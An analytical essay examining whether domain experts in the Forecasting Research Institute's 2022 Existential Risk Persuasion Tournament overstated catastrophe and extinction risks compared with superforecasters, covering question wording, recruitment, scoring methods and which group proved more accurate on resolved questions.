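# Did the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overstate the risks?

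## What the tournament asked and how far apart the two groups were

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about the chance that some disaster kills a large part of humanity, or all of it, before the end of this century. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock run, held it online from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters: people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run political and economic questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost. (Some of FRI's posts swap the two numbers. The 89 must belong to the superforecasters, since 88 of them answered the questions on AI.)

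The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Skeptics attribute the difference to alarm bias, a consistent tendency across subjects to put the probability of disaster higher than the evidence warrants. How well this explanation holds up depends first on exactly what the institute asked and how consistent the gap was.

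### Four months of argument

Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, described the tournament's design in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He and Tetlock applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. COVID-19 had drawn attention to pandemics, and the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a much-cited table of his own estimates of existential risks in the book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock found no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks. Existing estimates used incompatible definitions. A "bad outcome from AI", for example, could mean anything from public annoyance to human extinction.

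FRI spent about six months wording the questions. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at the 2022 population. Extinction meant that humans died out entirely or that the world population fell below 5,000. For most risks, participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

They did so in four stages. First, everyone made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next it merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had one more chance to update. Participants gave written reasons for their numbers at every stage, and by the end they had produced more than five million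 words. Besides the questions on existential risk, FRI assigned each person a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

FRI paid cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful, and it set aside funds for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. A bonus paid in 2100 would come too late to motivate forecasters, so for the distant questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The headline medians, however, summarise what participants said they believed themselves, and Karger calls those answers unincentivised.

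The participants' arguments changed their forecasts very little. On AI extinction by 2100, the AI experts started at 6% and finished at 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but as a ratio it shrank only from 12 to about 8, and Karger said there "wasn't that much convergence". The shift is statistically significant by the usual test only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which Karger was reluctant to do. More experts than superforecasters dropped out during the tournament.

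The groups moved apart on another question, the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters cut their estimate by an order of magnitude over the tournament, while the biology experts raised theirs slightly.

Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, remembers some that made no progress. An expert would cite the figures in Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion isn't evidence. In other exchanges, someone would point out a fact the other person had forgotten, and that person would concede and update. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, call the overall failure to converge their "most puzzling scientific question".

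### The medians for 2100

Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and FRI staff wrote up the nuclear results. The table shows their figures alongside those for pathogens and for all causes combined. The two "any cause" rows cover experts from every field, while the AI, nuclear and pathogen rows cover only domain experts, meaning XPT experts who answered questions in their own field.

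| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Respondents (superforecasters, experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | – |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 | – |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 88, 30 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 88, 29 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 | 88, 13 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 88, 13 |
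| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 73, 7 |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 73, 7 |
| Natural-pathogen catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 | 73, 7 |
| Natural-pathogen extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 | 73, 7 |

Where the experts' forecasts were higher than the superforecasters', they were between 2 and 100 times as high, and the ratio was larger for extinction than for catastrophe for every cause in the table. The gap also grew with severity in the nuclear forecasts for 2030. The groups nearly agreed on the chance that a single nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by then, with superforecasters at 4% and experts at 4.5%, though only four nuclear experts answered. The experts' forecasts were twice as high for a nuclear catastrophe and twenty times as high for nuclear extinction.

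Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. The probability of extinction is roughly the product of two others:

P(extinction) ≈ P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe)

Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives only a rough estimate of the last factor, because two medians from the same group needn't belong to the same person. For AI the result is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. These are close, so most of the AI gap is about whether an AI catastrophe happens at all. For nuclear weapons the result is just under 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The groups differ by a factor of two on the chance of a nuclear catastrophe and by a factor of almost four on the chance that it leads to extinction. That fits FRI's suggestion that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from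 burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

Superforecasters thought that an engineered pathogen bad enough to kill a tenth of humanity would have only a 1.25% chance of killing everyone. The biology experts' medians imply a 33% chance.

That 100-fold difference rests on the answers of seven biology experts. FRI kept the questions about pathogen catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament because it feared participants would write down dangerous ideas when explaining their forecasts. It asked those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons, and only those seven experts completed the second survey. The median of seven answers is one person's answer, the fourth in order, so it would be rash for either side to base an argument on the ratio.

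The size of the disagreement also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Extinction from an engineered pathogen has the largest ratio in the table, but the two medians are less than one percentage point apart. AI catastrophe has a ratio of under 6 and a gap of almost ten points. Karger declined to choose between the two measures. Someone multiplying the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do should care about the ratio, since a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in expected damage. Someone who wants to keep a risk below, say, 5% needs to know the absolute level. FRI reported that the groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and most similar on nuclear war. The table confirms the first claim, but the second is true only of the ratios, and only among the man-made disasters. In percentage points, the two catastrophe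 medians are closer for engineered pathogens (2.2 points apart) than for nuclear weapons (4 points).

### Where the experts were not higher

If the experts simply turned every dial towards disaster, they should have been higher on everything. They weren't.

The natural-pathogen catastrophe row in the table is one exception, with the experts at 0.85% and the superforecasters at 1%, but this looks more like noise among seven respondents than a considered view. The experts were higher on both a milder outcome and a more severe one: more than twice as high on whether a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years (8.14% against 3.63%), and over five times as high on natural-pathogen extinction.

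The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.0043%. Before the tournament, Karger had wondered whether experts might be poorly calibrated on small probabilities and so give higher figures for everything. He took this result as evidence against that. Asteroids have left a long geological record from which to estimate a rate, and where such a record exists, the two groups' estimates nearly matched.

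Williams lists several more exceptions among the questions on how a biological disaster might come about. FRI asked for the expected number of laboratory escapes that would kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. The median biology expert said 0.5 and the median superforecaster 0.68. These totals can include fractions because an outbreak of disputed origin adds 0.3, for example, if a panel later gives a 30% chance that it came from a laboratory. For bioweapon attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the experts' median was zero for both state and non-state attacks, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by others. The experts also predicted fewer international public health emergencies. But they expected more bioweapon attacks that kill over 1,000 people (3.4 by 2050, against the superforecasters' 2) and more countries with bioweapons programmes (10.5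 against 7).

The two groups split in a similar way on the nuclear questions. Superforecasters expected more warheads worldwide and more countries with nuclear weapons than the experts did, but the experts saw a higher risk that somebody would use the weapons. Few nuclear specialists answered these shorter-run questions, so this too is a loose indication.

The experts' biology answers are hard to reconcile. A 1% chance that engineered pathogens wipe out humanity by 2100 is very high, yet the median expert expected zero bioweapon attacks with even 100,000 deaths by 2050. Taken literally, an expected number of zero means that such an attack can't happen by then, since any chance of one would raise the expectation above zero. Some experts may have given the most likely number instead of the average, or placed nearly all the danger after 2050. Williams offers two other explanations. One or both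 groups may never have connected their overall estimate with their estimates for the routes to disaster, or the experts may have had in mind a route that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen by itself and so might not count as a "non-state actor". If Williams's first explanation is right, it is a good reason to doubt the 1% estimate, whether or not the superforecasters were right.

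In a parallel survey, FRI found that college graduates gave higher estimates of nuclear risk than the nuclear experts did. The 478 graduates gave a median of 10% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for nuclear extinction, compared with the experts' 8% and 0.55%.

### Three claims in one charge

FRI's own researchers make a version of the charge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They argue that if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, their forecasts should have moved closer together over the four months. They think the failure to converge makes more sense if participants were "boundedly rational agents searching for confirmatory evidence", and if they searched more freely the longer it would take for events to prove them wrong. As support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts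 for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people would be about AI in the long run.

This is suggestive but has gaps. The experts are not the same group as the strongest proponents of AI risk. Confirmation bias could have kept the superforecasters' numbers down as easily as it kept the experts' numbers up. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will be manageable for years and then very dangerous would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Karger was more even-handed in the interview, saying that perhaps "experts are biased and maybe think that the risks are higher" than they are, or perhaps the superforecasters don't know enough about the subject.

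*How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post, takes a blunter view. It sides with the superforecasters because of their better track record, though it calls their own figures "troublingly high". Many readers must have likewise concluded that the experts exaggerate, because the experts gave higher figures and the superforecasters have the better record. But showing that the experts had an alarm bias requires three claims, each of which could be true while the next is false: that their figures were consistently higher than the superforecasters', that their figures were too high, and that their disposition, not their knowledge, made them so.

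The experts' median forecasts for 2100 were higher than the superforecasters' for every man-made disaster in the table, but the results were mixed for the events that might lead up to one. We can't tell from one tournament whether different experts would have given the same answers.

Whether the experts' estimates were too high is much harder to establish. Both groups could be far above the truth, or far below it, and Karger warns against assuming that the right answer lies between them. Reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would provide very little evidence. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 97.87% and the experts gave it 88%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.11. A catastrophe would favour the experts by a factor of 5.6. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports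 that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the shorter-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

FRI found that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A gloomy temperament would produce that pattern, but so would a reasoned belief that each danger increases the others, for instance because better AI makes pathogens easier to design. Karger thinks it is impossible to tell from these data which explanation is right.

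The nuclear forecasts add mixed evidence on whether specialist knowledge explains the gap between experts and superforecasters. Nuclear specialists and XPT experts from other fields both put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 8%, compared with the superforecasters' 4%. If knowledge of nuclear weapons explained that gap, the experts from other fields should have given a lower figure than the specialists. They did for nuclear extinction, giving 0.19%, compared with 0.55% for the specialists and 0.074% for the superforecasters. But the general existential-risk experts, who were not nuclear specialists either, gave 0.7%, the highest figure of any expert group. The extinction comparisons rest on 13 specialists and 14 general existential-risk experts, so a few different answers could have reversed the order.

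## Whether recruitment or question design produced the gap

An obvious suspicion about the experts' higher figures is that FRI found its experts among people who were already worried. To recruit them, it wrote to organisations that work on existential risk, to university departments and to research labs, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two independent analysts judged their publications and work histories, a third settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. Karger et al. count 32 AI experts among the 80, along with 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity, 12 biology experts, 12 nuclear experts and 9 climate experts. (FRI's later posts have 14 biology and 13 nuclear experts, perhaps because a few people fitted more than one category.)

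### Who signed up and who stayed

The experts varied a lot in seniority. Williams reports that eight of the 14 biology experts were graduate students and one was a professor. Six specialised in health security, but only one in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering, the fields closest to the question about engineered pathogens. Fewer than half of the 80 experts (44%) had worked for more than 200 hours (about five working weeks) in the previous year directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

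The experts' link to effective altruism is more awkward for them. Many people in this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, treat existential risk as a priority. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When a reader asked whether this had skewed the biology sample, Williams replied that FRI expected its biology experts to be more worried than, say, the people at a Global Health Security Conference. FRI had recruited some of these experts through a post on the movement's forum. Williams added that it wasn't clear what population a representative sample of biorisk experts would come from.

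The selection argument starts from the fact, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) concedes, that people who fear a risk are more likely to make a career of studying it, and more likely again to give up months of spare time to argue about it. A commenter on FRI's announcement argued that personality also plays a part. Superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments all the time, but it is unusual for a working scientist to do so, and those who agree may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. As evidence, the commenter cited the dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

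Dropouts can't have created the gap, at least for AI. The AI experts' median for extinction was already 12 times the superforecasters' at the start, before anyone had left. The final medians also seem to include the last forecasts of people who quit, since a 19% dropout rate would leave about 72 superforecasters and the AI medians are based on 88. Dropouts could have affected the biology results more, because only seven of the 14 experts answered the closing survey. But even there, Williams found the same shifts between the opening and closing surveys when comparing only people who had answered both.

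A rough calculation suggests how much of the AI gap recruitment could explain. FRI published the individual forecasts. Leaving aside two very low outliers, the 29 AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 are spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.1% to near certainty. Suppose that 42% of these experts, or 12 people, had ties to effective altruism and gave the 12 highest answers. Without them, the median would fall from 3% to roughly 0.5%, not far above the superforecasters' 0.38%. Recruitment could therefore in principle account for most of the gap, but this is the worst case. It is very unlikely that all 12 were more worried than all of the other 17, and if the two groups didn't differ, removing the 12 would change nothing. Comparing the forecasts of experts who had and hadn't been to an effective altruism meetup would be a far better test.

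However, people who work on a risk tend to know more about it than others do, as well as fear it more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If this is because reading the arguments makes people worry, a sample that overrepresents safety-minded experts also overrepresents well-informed ones. But the skeptics are right about selection if people read the arguments because they are already worried. Finding out which comes first would require following the same people as they learn about the subject.

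The superforecasters were a selected group too. They had earned the label in a 2015 study or ranked near the top of later tournaments run by Good Judgment Inc., the forecasting company that helped FRI recruit them. Selecting people this way favors skill, but possibly also a habit of expecting little change, because nothing dramatic usually happens over a year or two. One superforecaster who took part recalled that many of the others suspected that AI progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before.

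Accounts differ on how hard participants worked. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. But one participant, whom FRI apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied being one and said that only about a third of the group had joined in the discussion. Another reported seeing people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the later deadline includes the earlier one. This participant had put AI extinction at 22%, and so had reason to think poorly of the others' forecasts. A few such errors would hardly move the median of 88 people's answers. Widespread inattention would, but these anecdotes come from only a few teams.

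### Field knowledge or a shared outlook

The nuclear forecasts allow a partial test. FRI recruited nuclear specialists and experts from other fields in the same way, so if the two groups' nuclear forecasts agree, that would suggest a shared outlook rather than specialist knowledge.

On catastrophe by 2100 they do agree, and for nearer dates the Forecasting Research Institute's medians are slightly higher for the experts from other fields (1.4% against the specialists' 1% by 2030, and 4% against 3.4% by 2050). On extinction, the experts from other fields fall between the specialists and the superforecasters. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median, as before, gives the rough chance that a nuclear catastrophe would finish humanity off:

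| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied chance of extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Experts from other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| General existential-risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |

The experts from other fields agree with the specialists about how likely a nuclear catastrophe is, and with the superforecasters about how likely such a catastrophe is to cause extinction. The specialists' extra pessimism is therefore about whether humanity would survive, which depends heavily on nuclear winter. Taken at face value, the 7.4-fold gap between specialists and superforecasters on extinction is a factor of 2.6 that all the experts share, multiplied by a factor of 2.9 that only the specialists add.

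The second factor may reflect fear as well as knowledge, since people may go into nuclear policy because they fear nuclear war in particular. One XPT team wrote that most research on nuclear winter seems to come from people who have campaigned for arms control, and that it was hard to tell whether the models had led to the campaigning or the reverse. The first factor could come from knowledge rather than bias, because experts in AI or biology may know things about how institutions fail that are also relevant to nuclear war.

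Questions that FRI asked after the tournament offer another way to test whether specialist knowledge explains the gap on AI. FRI told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and on this assumption they gave human extinction a 1% chance. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. If the two groups had disagreed mainly about how fast AI would progress, which is where AI researchers should know most, assuming that AGI arrives should have closed most of the gap, but the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' only fell from about 9 to 6.

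But FRI also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined by world output rising within a year to more than 115% of its previous record. On that assumption the superforecasters again said 1% and the experts said 3%, just three times as high. It is unclear why the experts gave a lower risk here than when they assumed the end of human labour, and with only 23 of them answering, the difference may be noise. Either way, some of the disagreement remains when both groups assume that powerful AI exists. They still disagree about how such systems would behave and how governments and armies would respond, and a background in machine learning is only partly relevant to those questions.

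Differences between groups this small need error bars, and reviewers of the tournament report wanted further statistical inference. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published their reviews, including *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). It later used an AI model to compare the report with the journal version. According to that comparison, the journal version did not add the inference the reviewers wanted.

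### Odds, percentages and published estimates

The way the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its questions could have raised everyone's figures. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. FRI then surveyed people from the same sample again, this time giving them examples of very unlikely events and asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage. According to a discussion under FRI's announcement, the estimates fell about a million-fold, to less than 1 in 10 million.

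FRI switched from percentages to odds and added examples of very rare events at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Asking for percentages may nudge people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. Or the examples may have lowered the answers, in which case the second set of figures is no more trustworthy than the first. To separate the two effects, FRI would have to ask for percentages with the examples and for odds without them.

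An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, since most of the experts had already thought about their views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. A critic replied that a million-fold effect could shrink a great deal and still matter. In the critic's hypothetical, asking for odds would lower the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The medians for AI extinction would then be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the gap would be gone. If both groups' answers fell by the same factor, however, the experts' median would still be eight times the superforecasters', and both groups' original answers would have been far too high.

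Some evidence suggests that the experts didn't share the public's difficulty with small percentages. The graduates' median forecasts for nuclear extinction were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, as if 1% were the smallest answer available. The nuclear specialists' medians for the same dates were 0.02%, 0.12% and 0.55%. For extinction from natural causes, the experts gave about 0.004%, close to the superforecasters' figure, so they could have given an equally small number for AI. Their small probabilities may still be inaccurate. Karger told Rodriguez, the podcast's host, that nobody yet knows how best to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low.

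Critics also suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' first median was 6%, which fits that suspicion, but they had moved down to 3% by the end. The superforecasters saw the same list and ended at 0.38%. Anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected the experts much more than the superforecasters. It may have, since the experts had more reason to trust the sources.

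Anchors can also hold forecasts down. The participant with the 22% estimate thought that others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest figure they could respectably give. Outside AI, there is little sign that forecasts were consistently pulled towards Ord's numbers. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, for a broader set of outcomes and a period running to 2120. The nuclear specialists' figure for extinction alone was more than five times that. Ord put the risk from engineered pathogens at 3.3%, and the biology experts' figure was less than a third of that.

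### Predicting what other people will say

A few months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identified slow feedback on accuracy as a basic obstacle to forecasting such risks. FRI used reciprocal scoring to get around this problem. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI could score those predictions as soon as it had collected the forecasts.

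Suppose Ana thinks AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 2% and the experts' 8%. Ben thinks the chance is 1%, and guesses medians of 0.5% and 3%. The medians turn out to be 0.38% and 3%. Ana is off by 1.6 and 5 percentage points, and Ben by 0.1 and zero, so Ben scores better. Their own beliefs about AI don't affect the score. The hope is that people who are good at predicting what a careful group will conclude are also good at weighing the evidence, so that Ben's own 1% deserves more attention than Ana's 10%. Hadshar cites some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they also do for forecasts about 2100.

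In both groups, the people with better scores gave lower estimates of the risk:

| AI risk by 2100 | Number of people | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 30 (29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring fifth of AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

A skeptic could cite this table as evidence that the experts overstated the risks. The best-scoring AI experts give extinction a lower probability than the superforecasters' overall median, and their probability of catastrophe is within a factor of two of the best-scoring superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency for every source of risk it asked about.

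Five people is very few, though, and the score has a deeper problem. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so Hadshar allows that their advantage may reflect familiarity rather than better judgment.

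An expert with a low estimate could also score well without any insight, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who puts AI extinction at 20%, and guesses that everyone else does too, misses the superforecasters' median by almost 20 points and the experts' by 17. An expert who says 0.3% and makes the same assumption misses by less than 0.1 and 2.7 points respectively. A scoring rule based on ratios would treat the two more equally, but the second expert would still have the advantage of agreeing with the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so it doesn't support the idea that good scores identify good long-range judges.

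### Does the gap grow as the deadline recedes?

Karger and colleagues, who organised the tournament, come closest to alleging bias in their 2025 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, where they suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence more freely when no embarrassing feedback was due. If so, one might expect the gap between experts and superforecasters to widen for later dates. On AI extinction, the difference between the two groups' medians does grow, from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 1.1 for 2050 and 2.6 for 2100, but differences in points tend to grow anyway because cumulative probabilities rise with time. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' falls from 200 for 2030 to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. For the nuclear specialists' extinction forecasts, the ratio to the superforecasters' falls from 20 to 12 and then 7 over the same dates.

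This doesn't refute the article, whose evidence comes from the strongest AI-risk proponents, not the experts as a whole. Ratios between numbers as small as 0.02% and 0.0001% are also unreliable. An extinction forecast for 2030 carries little risk of embarrassment, because someone who said 0.02% would expect humanity to survive until then. The fear of being proved wrong should have more effect on questions such as the cost of training an AI model, where errors soon become apparent. Still, the medians don't independently support the idea that the experts became less restrained as the dates moved further away.

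The article's other evidence is that these proponents overestimated how worried others would be. Anyone with an extreme view would make this kind of error if they assumed that others thought as they did, so it would be evidence of alarm bias in particular only if the least worried participants didn't underestimate everyone else's concern.

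## Which group was more accurate where the outcome is known

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI published the scores that September. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between its most and least accurate groups of participants, which is roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles and is not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

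Neither group did especially well, though. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but they were not more accurate than the trend rule.

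FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts deserve trust. It sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100, but every correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero. That removes the usual argument for preferring the superforecasters' long-run medians, which is their better record, but it doesn't support the experts' medians either. The analysis could have missed a modest link, since most people answered only some of the 38 questions, which made their accuracy scores noisy and any real correlation harder to detect.

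### The superforecasters' reputation

The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%, which may make the tie surprising, rests on an uneven comparison. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, Institute for Progress, 2023) traced the figure, first leaked to the *Washington Post*, to an unpublished study that used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. On a like-for-like comparison, the amateurs' advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant. The amateurs were also a mix of superforecasters and ordinary forecasters.

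There is little other evidence. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found only one study comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was about infectious disease, and the forecasters were about 3% better. The Institute for Progress adds that in a project with 217 questions on that subject, experts who also had forecasting experience did best. These experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

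Three months before the XPT began, technicalities and colleagues guessed, with 40% confidence, that knowing the field might help more in complicated subjects such as machine learning.

### Four results in AI

On AI, that guess looks right. FRI asked how well the best models would do on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). It also asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

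| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further out every time. The last column is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the result was according to the experts than according to the superforecasters. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

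2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should then favour the experts by 65 to 1.

But the questions aren't independent. Rapid improvement in the same family of technology produced all four results, so a person who expected that improvement would have raised all four probabilities. In the extreme case, where an Olympiad gold was certain to come with high scores on the other three tests, the probability of all four results is just the probability of the gold, and the combined ratio is 3.7. The real strength of the evidence is probably between 3.7 and 65, and it could well be near the bottom of that range.

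These are also only four of the 38 questions, and the experts did worse on some of the others. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Alarmists would be unlikely to overestimate progress in green energy. Specialists in both AI and green energy expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were right about AI but wrong about green energy.

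AI has since gone far beyond school contests. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

None of this shows that the experts are right about extinction. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on how capable AI becomes and on what people and machines then do with those capabilities. The four results measure only how capable AI has become. The two groups disagreed about extinction even when FRI told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

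People can also predict AI capabilities well but misjudge their effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of that year. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but their median for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low.

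The experts did worse at forecasting AI's effects in the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. That rating is the company's own assessment rather than a direct measure of the danger, and it isn't very surprising when an event with a 30% forecast happens. Still, these aren't the errors one would expect from people who exaggerate every threat.

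### A nuclear attack that didn't happen

FRI also asked how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 1.5% for the 37 superforecasters who answered and 2% for the four nuclear experts. No such attack took place. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 98.5% and the experts 98%, so the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour is

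98.5 / 98 ≈ 1.005

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the superforecasters by 50.1% to 49.9%. The forecasts covered about 26 months. At this rate, a ratio of 10 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour would take some 450 such periods without an attack, or nearly a thousand years. A single attack would have favoured the experts by a factor of 1.33, enough to cancel more than 50 periods without one.

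One reason is that the two forecasts were close together, but another is that the absence of a rare disaster is only weak evidence against an exaggerated forecast. Suppose that the true risk over those 26 months was 0.2% and the experts had exaggerated it tenfold, to 2%. The probability of no disaster would have been 99.8% on an accurate forecast and 98% on the exaggerated one, a ratio of only 1.018. So a forecaster can overstate the risk of a rare disaster tenfold for decades with almost no loss in measured accuracy. Until the disaster happens, a forecaster who understates the risk tenfold will even look slightly better than an accurate one.

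In general, if one person gives a disaster a small probability p and another gives it a larger but still small probability q, then

- a quiet period favours the lower forecast by a factor of about 1 + (q − p)
- a disaster favours the higher forecast by a factor of q / p.

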